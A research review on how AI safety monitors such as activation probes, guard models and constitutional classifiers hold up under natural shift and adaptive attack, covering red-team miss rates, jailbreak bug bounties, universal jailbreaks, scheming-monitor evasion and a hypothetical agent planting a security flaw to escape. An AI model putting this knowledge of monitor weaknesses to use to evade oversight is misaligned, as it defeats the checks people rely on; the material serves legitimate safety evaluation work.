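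The paraphrasing experiment covers only harmless questions. Its results suggest that a harmful request in an unfamiliar style might pass as harmless, which is the outcome an adversary would want, but the experiment does not measure how often this would happen.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time on the same kinds of data. The information was therefore available, but the probes did not use it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, recovered some of it. Before reading the activations, they added a short instruction to classify the request, which improved AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points. An instruction to choose between two meaningless labels, A and B, worked about as well on two of the three models. David and Fomin do not claim that the resulting probe recognises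 harm as such.

Training a probe on a single pair of datasets makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Fomin trained probes on about 16 datasets at a time, and their performance dropped much less on new data. The collapse that Wang and colleagues found is therefore good evidence of what a narrowly trained probe learns, but not a reliable estimate of how a broadly trained one would perform.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

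*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on new data. Its probes detect conversations in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes entirely on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical records, mental health discussions and tool use. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models that need about a million times as much computation.

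The training data probably explains part of the difference. The first examples GPT-4o wrote relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations and then write each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify too easily. Every test set contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so a monitor could not infer the answer by recognising the dataset.

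Other features of the study made the task easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's own idea of high stakes, although people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. The team also discarded ambiguous conversations, which a deployed monitor would have to classify.

The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, despite its high AUROC, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes are more suitable as a first filter than as the only monitor in settings where false alarms directly affect users.

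Small accidental changes can also affect recall much more than AUROC. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message. A probe's AUROC barely moved, from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, which means its miss rate rose more than fivefold. The probe read the activations at the very end of the message, where a nearby error has the largest effect. When the researchers added a short fixed text after the message and read the activations there, the drop in recall shrank from 12 points to 0.6.

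### Examples from the target data

A few examples of the new data can recover much of the lost performance. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, adding 32 labelled conversations from the test sources to the training data clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. The 20 Swahili conversations in MOOD similarly reduced false alarms. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that the amount of synthetic training data a probe needs depends on how many kinds of case the data has to cover, not on how difficult each kind is.

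When the shift comes from replacing the monitored model, a probe may need no new labels. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how similar its activations are to those of a shared set of reference examples. A probe trained on these similarities in one model can work in another. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, keeping 85% would mean an AUROC of 0.84. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained directly on the new model would have worked.

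These repairs work because the new data does not change while the developer adapts to it. Swahili speakers, for example, keep writing in Swahili after a monitor learns to handle it. An adversary, however, can switch to another kind of request when one stops getting through, which leaves the developer with newly collected examples from the wrong distribution.

### Stored attacks in benchmarks

Many of these benchmarks contain attacks, but the attacks are fixed, like the stored jailbreaks in the Gemini probe study, so they do not test a monitor against an opponent who adapts to it. MOOD's jailbreaks come from two published sources. Fomin's datasets include inputs from a challenge in which people adapted their attacks to the defences they faced, but those defences did not include Fomin's probe. The high-stakes study uses a public red-teaming collection as one of its six test sets.

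McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult examples by hand. They found that a single alarming word could trigger a false alarm, and that tone or surrounding text could lower the score of a risky message. They used these examples to explore weaknesses, not to estimate a miss rate.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two kinds of monitor intended to require less computation, using requests for help with biological weapons. One kind used probes, and the other retrained only the last layer of the main model. The harmful test data were about 4,000 generated examples and 2,500 inputs that red-teamers had used successfully against another system. The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate monitor that adds 25% to the main model's computation. The best probes' performance was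 between that of separate monitors that add 2% and 9%. Because the stored attacks were developed against another system, these results may not hold against attackers who adapt to the monitors tested.

The red-teamers had attacked newer Claude models without knowledge of or access to the monitors that the study scored. Cunningham and colleagues point out that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they read the activations of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. They give a similar warning about cascades. Adding a low-compute first stage sometimes slightly improved the score on the fixed test set, but an attacker who can reliably get past it never faces the second stage. They conclude that the monitors need adaptive red-teaming before anyone relies on them. Direct attack could also reverse the ranking of probes and separate monitors, as it reversed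 the ranking of CLIP and a standard image classifier. A fixed attack set cannot show whether this would happen.

A poor benchmark score is more informative than a good one about how a monitor will perform against opponents. If a probe misses 57% of the requests in HarmBench, as Fomin's did at its default threshold, anyone who copies those requests can expect to evade the probe at least that often without adapting anything. A probe that catches nearly all of them may still miss others, and because the benchmark includes no second attempt after a refusal, it doesn't measure how quickly an opponent would find one.

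## Studies that test the same monitor under both kinds of shift

If a benchmark and a red-teaming exercise test different monitors, a difference between their results could come from the monitors or from how the testers chose the inputs. A few studies avoid this problem by scoring the same monitors on several kinds of input. Most are small and use limited opponents, but they are the most direct evidence of whether a monitor's score under natural shift predicts its performance against an opponent.

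### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues compared 16 classifiers that flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash that seek help with cyberattacks. Three are prompted language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. The other 13 are activation probes, which differ mainly in how they combine the values for individual tokens into one score.

The simplest probe averages over all tokens. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens and its harmful sentence has 30, that sentence contributes one part in 30,000 to the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of tokens with a little weight each can still outweigh the few that matter. A MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring token. Length can't dilute its score, but a long harmless text is more likely to contain a token that scores high. A rolling probe is a compromise that averages over windows of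 ten tokens and keeps the highest-scoring window. These probes usually have about ten heads, which score the tokens in parallel, and they add up the heads' scores. Two more designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions.

The training data consisted of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several turns. The team also trained one probe on long inputs, which increased its training compute 22-fold. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They set the thresholds on the same validation data, which contained only short prompts. The prompted models have no threshold because they return a verdict directly.

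Four test sets measure misses on attacks that differ from the short requests. The long-context attacks combine a harmful request with enough code to nearly reach the model's maximum input length. These and the multi-turn attacks change the format of a request, and neither were chosen for having caused a classifier to fail. The other two sets are the stored jailbreaks and the red-team prompts, which a language model rewrote once each.

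The table is sorted by red-team miss rate. The first numeric column shows the false positive rate on very long harmless inputs, and the others show miss rates.

| Classifier | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, MultiMax scoring | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
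| Linear probe, running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Rolling probe, 20 heads, MultiMax scoring | 6.5% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 2.8% | 22.7% |
| Rolling probe, MultiMax scoring | 1.9% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| AlphaEvolve probe, early version | 1.1% | 7.8% | 33.2% | 42.3% | 28.1% |
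| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Rolling probe (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
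| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Rolling probe, 20 heads | 1.0% | 5.2% | 32.1% | 3.6% | 50.6% |

The rolling probe that the team selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of plain short attacks, 2.4% of existing jailbreaks and 42.5% of red-team prompts. It therefore caught harmful requests more often when they came with a known jailbreak. The same was true of 12 of the 16 classifiers, perhaps because well-known jailbreaks add conspicuous text. But 15 of the 16 did worse on the red-team prompts than on plain short attacks. A developer who tested on existing jailbreaks instead of using a red team would have wrongly concluded that disguising a request doesn't help an attacker.

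The study's overall score would not have corrected this impression. That score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and the selected probe's overall weighted error was only 2.6%.

### How well each test predicted the red-team ranking

A test that gets the level wrong could still rank monitors correctly. Kramár and colleagues do not report how closely the rankings agree, so the correlations below are a new calculation from their published miss rates. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the classifiers in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a classifier's ranks on two tests and n is the number of classifiers, then

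ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had the eighth-lowest miss rate on red-team prompts. On multi-turn attacks it tied for fifth and sixth place, which counts as rank 5.5, so d is 2.5 and d² is 6.25. The squares for all 16 classifiers add up to 169, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 169 / (16 × 255) ≈ 0.75

Each figure in the table is the correlation between the miss rates on one test set and on red-team prompts. The formula is slightly inexact when there are ties, and the table uses an exact version with the unrounded rates.

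| Test set | All 16 classifiers | Without the three that flag most | Stricter thresholds (15 classifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain short attacks | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Long-context attacks | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Existing jailbreaks | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

Some of the agreement is trivial, because a classifier that flags nearly everything has a low miss rate on every test. The attention probe with MultiMax scoring missed only 3.9% of red-team prompts, but it flagged 44% of long harmless inputs and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The second column of figures leaves out the three classifiers that flagged the most long harmless inputs. Without them, the correlation for multi-turn attacks falls only to 0.66, but the correlation for existing jailbreaks disappears.

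The last column uses a second set of results from the same study, with thresholds chosen by giving misses a fifth of their usual weight. With these thresholds, the classifiers raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. The selected probe, for example, missed 69.6% of red-team prompts instead of 42.5%. The correlation for existing jailbreaks rises to 0.48, and the correlation for plain short attacks falls to 0.24. Only the multi-turn test predicts the red-team ranking well in all three columns, so the order of the other tests could easily differ in another study.

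Sixteen classifiers are also too few for precise estimates. If they were independent, rough 95% confidence intervals would run from 0.4 to 0.9 for multi-turn attacks and from −0.3 to 0.6 for existing jailbreaks. The true uncertainty is larger because the classifiers are closely related. The probes mostly share their training data, and some differ only in how they combine the token scores.

The multi-turn result may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of shift, because the probes' training data included 41 multi-turn attacks. The test therefore partly measures how well each probe design learned from a few examples of that format.

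Finally, every classifier faced the same 431 red-team prompts. The correlations therefore reflect performance on one fixed set of prompts, whereas a real opponent would look for weaknesses in the particular monitor in use. Attacks tailored to each monitor could change how the monitors rank, as they did for CLIP and a standard image classifier. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between natural and adversarial robustness in image classifiers, but they had removed the effect of ordinary accuracy, and the correlations here still include it.

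Even with a correlation of 0.75, predictions about an individual monitor can be far off. The final AlphaEvolve probe and the 20-head rolling probe both missed 32.1% of multi-turn attacks, but they missed 27.6% and 50.6% of red-team prompts, respectively.

### Changing one part of a monitor

The table also contains two comparisons that come close to showing one monitor before and after a change. Training the attention probe on long inputs reduced its miss rate under one natural shift, long-context attacks, by about 98%, from 87.9% to 1.3%. Its miss rate on red-team prompts fell by about 18%, from 43.4% to 35.5%. Some of the second improvement may come from the probe flagging more inputs in general, because its false positive rate on short harmless prompts also rose, from 0.3% to 0.6%.

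The other comparison is between two ways of combining the rolling probe's scores. Switching to MultiMax scoring lowered the red-team miss rate from 42.5% to 23.0% but raised the miss rate on existing jailbreaks from 2.4% to 3.6%. A developer who chose between the two versions by their results on existing jailbreaks would have rejected the one that missed fewer red-team attacks. The MultiMax version also flagged more harmless cybersecurity questions, 12.8% instead of 6.7%. Kramár and colleagues did not select it because its results varied more between random starting points.

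Neither comparison lets the opponent adapt after the change. The team did test giving their attacking model feedback between attempts, on 100 requests with 20 runs each. They compared its success rate with the rate expected from repeating the first attempt, which they calculated from each request's first-attempt success rate by treating the tries as independent. On average, repetition succeeded more often for every number of attempts above one. Letting the attacker see successful and failed examples from other runs gave it only a negligible advantage over repetition. This attacker therefore learned little from its failures, but a more capable one might learn much more. The team acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

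### One monitor against weaker and stronger attacks

In an AISI study, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production to flag dangerous behaviour by AI agents. They kept the monitor and the tasks the same and changed only the test attacks. For one type of attack, the measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they optimised the attack. The strongest versions of different types produced miss rates from 6.4% to 23.0%.

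Testing the monitor only with the weakest attacks would have given a miss rate about one fortieth as high as testing it with the strongest attacks of the same type. The researchers did not optimise any of the attacks against this monitor, so an opponent with access to it might evade it even more often. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) explains that developers depend on such invented attacks because they have no real examples of the behaviour they want to catch before a system is in use.

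The higher figures are not estimates of the miss rate in deployment either. Griffin and colleagues argue that a developer needs to show separately that synthetic attacks represent what a monitor would face in deployment. Synthetic transcripts can contain traces of the experiment. For example, an agent's written reasoning may mention a "side task" that appears nowhere in the instructions shown to the monitor. If the monitor flags transcripts because of such traces, the measured miss rate will be too low. Optimisation could also produce behaviour that no real agent would show, which might make the measured rate too high.

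If a real agent could behave as the transcripts show, then 23.0% is a lower bound on this monitor's worst-case error. Anyone who uses the figure this way has to justify that assumption. A developer might instead argue that the tests are conservative, meaning that real attacks would be no harder to catch, but this also needs justification. According to Griffin and colleagues, making a convincing case for either claim is an open problem.

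### Detecting unusual inputs when the opponent wants to look ordinary

In the MOOD benchmark, adding an out-of-distribution detector to a guard model improved recall on new kinds of failure. Such a detector helps against an attacker only if harmful inputs still look unusual when the attacker tries to make them look ordinary.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that a prompt must deviate from the statistical patterns of natural language to exploit a weakness in a language model. In their view, acceptable requests occupy a fairly compact region when a model represents their meaning as a list of numbers. A monitor could therefore learn what normal requests look like and flag everything else, without needing examples of harm or a constant supply of new attacks in its training data.

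Their system, T3, represents each prompt using three language models. It compares the prompt's position with those of about 40,000 harmless reference prompts, for instance by checking whether it falls within the neighbourhood of any of them, and flags prompts whose measurements are unusual for harmless text. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, T3 could catch 95% of the harmful inputs while flagging only 2.0% of harmless ones. A specialised guard model flagged 75.2% of harmless inputs when catching the same share of harmful ones.

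The results were much less consistent on collections of harmful requests and attacks. To catch 95% of the prompts in AdvBench, the better of T3's two versions had to flag 16% of harmless prompts. It had to flag 45% for JailbreakBench, 59% for HarmBench and 81% for XSTest. Many of these collections contain harmful requests in plain language, which do not look unusual in the way the argument requires. All of the collections are fixed, so they do not test the central claim that an opponent cannot make a harmful request look typical.

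The high scores may also overstate what T3 learned about harm. In most of the tests, the harmful inputs came from the benchmark and the harmless ones came from the same general collection that supplied the reference prompts, so a detector could separate the two by recognising their source. This matters especially for the reported success in more than 14 languages, because a system that treated every foreign-language prompt as harmful would do well on that test. On a different benchmark, which contains harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, T3 flagged 22% to 25% of harmless prompts, compared with 15% for a version of Llama Guard.

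The paper's mathematical results are compatible with both sides of the argument. If a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the region that harmless prompts occupy, one of T3's measures falls on average from 1 to 1 − α. If an attacker keeps all harmful prompts inside that region, α is zero and the measure does not fall. Other measures can still change if harmful prompts are distributed differently within the region. But this second result concerns averages over a large collection of prompts, and an attacker may need only one prompt that lies close to harmless ones.

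*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors on pictures altered to fool an image classifier. None performed well enough, and only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, could detect some of the attacks on ImageNet pictures. The attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector, so the test was easier than one in which the attacker tries to deceive both. The altered pictures still showed the same objects as the training data, which may explain why most detectors did not flag them.

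*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a way to detect shift from changes in a monitor's scores over time. The method compares the most recent scores with earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of the two samples that fall at or below that score. It detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after about 40 inputs on average. Most of these shifts replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones, so the test measured how well the method detects a large change in traffic, not whether the monitor had become less accurate.

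A single attacker can easily avoid causing such a change. One request among the last 100 can alter the statistic by at most 0.01, but in a standard test of two samples of 100, the difference must be about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. The alarm could still detect an attack that many people copy, or an automated search that sends many requests.

Leong also tested whether a second classifier could catch inputs that an attacker had fitted to the first. Of 49 such inputs that the first classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard caught 37 (75.5%), and the best alternative caught 93.9%. The attacker had not tried to evade the second classifier. In another experiment, an attacker with full access targeted two closely related classifiers at once, and both scored the input as safe for 11 of 20 prompts. The prompts and classifiers differed between the experiments, so the rates are not directly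 comparable. Leong recommends the second classifier as a tripwire for attackers who do not adapt to it.

### Training a monitor against an attacker

Adversarial training has had mixed effects on image classifiers under natural shift, but an early result for monitors of AI agents is more encouraging. In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) studied a monitor that reads an agent's conversation and tool calls and scores them from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extreme scheming). They trained an attacking model to conceal scheming from the monitor, then trained the monitor on the concealed cases it had missed.

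After training against one attacker, the monitor was substantially harder to evade and modestly better at detecting scheming in general, including on data unlike its training data. The tests used six other language models as attackers, none of which had played a part in the training, so the monitor had not just learned to recognise the training attacker's patterns. Each attacker rewrote transcripts that both the original and the retrained monitor had flagged, so the two monitors were compared on the same starting material.

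The test attackers followed instructions to evade the monitor, but the researchers did not train them to do so. A stricter test would train a new attacker against the improved monitor and measure how much of the gain remained. The result also covers only one direction of influence, in which work on chosen shift improved performance under natural shift. A developer who trains on more varied ordinary data is relying on that work to improve performance under chosen shift. The closest evidence for this effect is the attention probe's training on long inputs, which brought only a small gain against the red team.

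### Larger monitors

Little is known about whether larger text monitors are more robust to both natural and adversarial shift, because studies rarely vary size alone and then test the monitor under both. The three Gemini models in the probe study offer some evidence. Flash had lower miss rates than the smaller Flash-Lite on all four test sets in the table, including long-context attacks (6% against 55%) and red-team prompts (21% against 42%). The more capable Pro missed 13% of long-context attacks and 34% of red-team prompts, which is worse than Flash but better than Flash-Lite.

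Pro was also less likely to flag. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of short harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. When a model has no adjustable threshold, its ability to recognise attacks is hard to separate from its tendency to flag. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other instructions for the models and found that they mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. The comparison therefore gives no clear evidence that Pro is worse at recognising attacks than Flash.

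Results under natural shift alone also vary, as they did between the two model families tested on MOOD. Ganguly and colleagues tested two versions of Llama Guard on six collections of toxic text. On all six, the version with 12 billion parameters had a lower AUROC than an earlier version with 1 billion. The versions come from different generations, so size may not be the cause, but a larger monitor is not always better, even without an adversary.

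### Labels that stay valid under optimisation

Measuring how often a monitor misses harmful inputs requires labels that identify which inputs are harmful. Under natural shift, a small rate of labelling errors usually has little effect on the measured miss rate. In an adversarial test, the search for inputs that the monitor passes can also find mislabelled inputs.

Suppose testers rewrite 1,000 harmful requests, and 900 of the rewrites lose their harmful meaning. The monitor misses 10 of the 100 that are still harmful, so its true miss rate is 10%, and it correctly passes 855 of the 900 harmless ones. A language model then judges which rewrites are harmful. It recognises all 100 harmful ones but also mislabels 2% of the others. This adds 18 rewrites to the harmful total, and the monitor passed about 17 of them. The measured miss rate is

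(10 + 17) / (100 + 18) ≈ 23%

Most of the recorded misses are the judge's mistakes. If 500 rewrites were still harmful and 500 were harmless, the measured miss rate with the same judge and monitor would be about 12%. An attacker that learns from recorded successes makes the problem worse, because it can learn to produce requests that the judge mislabels.

Kramár and colleagues check the model's answer to each rewrite, because a rewrite that has lost its harmful meaning should produce a harmless answer. Their attack search counts a rewrite as a success only if the monitor passes it and a judge finds the answer at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. The judge can still make mistakes, and the team suspect that labelling errors account for some of the misses in their data.

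For some monitors, the harm is hard to define. *Misalignment classifiers*, an article by researchers at AISI, compares two types of monitor. A control monitor is meant to prevent a concrete outcome, such as an agent copying secret files to an outside server, so testers can simulate the attack and check whether the files were copied. A misalignment classifier is meant to recognise that an agent knowingly acted against its instructions, and testers cannot establish what the agent knew by measuring the outcome.

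In the article's example, an agent adds a security flaw to a company's code and writes in its notes that this is an opportunity to escape. Anyone reading the transcript would call the flaw intentional. To get the transcript past the classifier, a red team would first remove the note. But without the note, the flaw could be an honest mistake, so a classifier that passes the transcript may not have made an error. Further optimisation therefore produces more ambiguous cases instead of clear failures. The red team can keep optimising against the control monitor without this problem, because it is always clear whether the files left.

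The article therefore recommends testing misalignment classifiers on a wide variety of real and synthetic examples, without searching for the worst case. Once a classifier is in use, reviewers can read the transcripts it flags to find out how often those flags are correct. Measuring how much it misses is difficult because, if it flags 0.1% of transcripts, any misses are among the other 99.9%, and reviewers cannot read enough of those to find many rare cases.

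## Red-teaming of deployed safeguards

A monitor that blocks requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks is easier to red-team than a misalignment classifier, because testers can check whether the AI system gave a harmful answer. Developers invite or hire people to try to get such answers from a working system, which usually combines monitors with a model trained to refuse. These testers change their attacks when they see what the system blocks, so they can find weaknesses that a fixed attack set would miss.

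### How a red-team exercise works

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that read requests to Claude and Claude's replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained them on conversations that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find.

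Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, which Anthropic defined as making at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the attack got the system to answer.

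A language model graded each answer against a list of key points from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half of that model's average score. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. A real attacker would get less feedback, because most people cannot tell whether a technical answer about weapons is correct.

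Anthropic announced an invitation-only bug bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. AISI red-teams OpenAI's biological safeguards as part of a continuing collaboration, rather than as a test for a single launch.

### Why the results are times and costs

The success rate per attempt is hard to interpret when attackers choose what to send. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against several systems. A model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to avoid the classifiers. With both classifiers, the rate was 0.5%. Neither figure is an attacker's chance of success, because someone who finds an approach that works can reuse it for every later request.

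The time or money that attackers need to find a working approach is more informative, and so is how widely the approach works. Researchers look especially for a universal jailbreak, one approach that gets detailed answers to most or all of the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a person without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon. If a project needs ten detailed answers and the chance of getting each is 60%, independently, the chance of getting all ten is

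0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The 60% figure comes from the bounty's most successful participant, and Sharma and colleagues use a similar model as an illustration. A universal jailbreak removes the protection that independence gives, because an approach that works on one question will probably work on the others.

### Constitutional Classifiers on stored attacks and against people

Bounty participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. When the grader required only half the unguarded model's detail, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. No report answered more than five when the grader required full detail. These results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

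Some of these partial successes were weaker than their scores suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mainly exploited the grading, with answers that scored well but were less useful than the unguarded model's. Another report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, which a real attacker could have used.

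The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a version to guard against chemical weapons misuse that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article, reports a test on 10,000 synthetic attack prompts and a demonstration in which anyone could try to defeat the system.

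| Test | Attacks or attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bug bounty | 183 people, about 4,720 hours over two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Later version, stored attacks | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Public demonstration | 339 people, about 3,700 hours over seven days | One universal jailbreak |

Sharma and colleagues had also found in automated tests that no single way of transforming a request got answers to all ten questions, which they took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. The demonstration apparently used much the same system. No participant got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their approaches universal and another borderline.

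The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. A developer could normally investigate users who keep triggering a classifier and fix weaknesses as it learns of them. The demonstration and the bounty also differed in their questions and feedback, so the prototype's strictness may not be the only reason it held.

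The number of hours depends on which participants are counted. The 339 people in the table, who each got past at least one question, spent 3,700 hours. Almost 14,000 people tried the demonstration, for a total of more than 10,000 hours. Participants found only one universal jailbreak, so either total could be reported as the hours per success, but neither is the time that the successful team needed.

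### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports similar bounties on four systems. The earliest uses separate classifiers for requests and replies. The second uses one classifier that reads each reply together with the request. The third is a two-stage cascade, and the fourth, the production system, is a cascade whose first stage is a probe. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

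| System | Production traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production system had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per query and added about one fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. But the counts are too small for a firm ranking. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 48% of the time. At the rate for separate classifiers, the average would be 3.7, and one or none would still occur about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that vulnerabilities are independent. The exercises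 also differed in the Claude model they protected and in some of their questions and payments.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The average discovery time for the cascade was 33 hours. The universal attack on the single classifier took 100 hours to find, although that system and the cascade had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per query.

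No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unsuccessful search is therefore evidence about attackers with similar skills, tools and time, but it can be misleading about better-equipped ones.

The same study used about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming to compare classifiers. A probe that read all of the model's layers let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A combination of the two did better, but the researchers chose the weighting using the same test data. The 1.4% is not comparable with the figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, because the first is based on individual harmful answers and the second on attacks that work on most of the questions.

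In its earlier study of low-compute monitors, Anthropic warned that probes might do relatively worse when attackers targeted them directly. The bounty addresses this concern. The production system, which relied on a probe, had done well on stored attacks. It also did well against human attackers and showed no sign of being easier to defeat than the systems without a probe.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

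Bounties run by different developers are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own questions, participants and definition of success. In June and July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, used the same procedure to test flagship models from four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled. The full test had 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The lower limits on cost in the table come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary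 of the results.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning none of these 1,500 attacks was universal. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all attacks work. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000 working attacks. The $14,000 is a lower limit on the expected cost of finding a working attack with FAR.AI's tools, if one exists.

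The limit also assumes an attacker who does not adapt. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues showed how much better adaptive attacks can work than non-adaptive ones.

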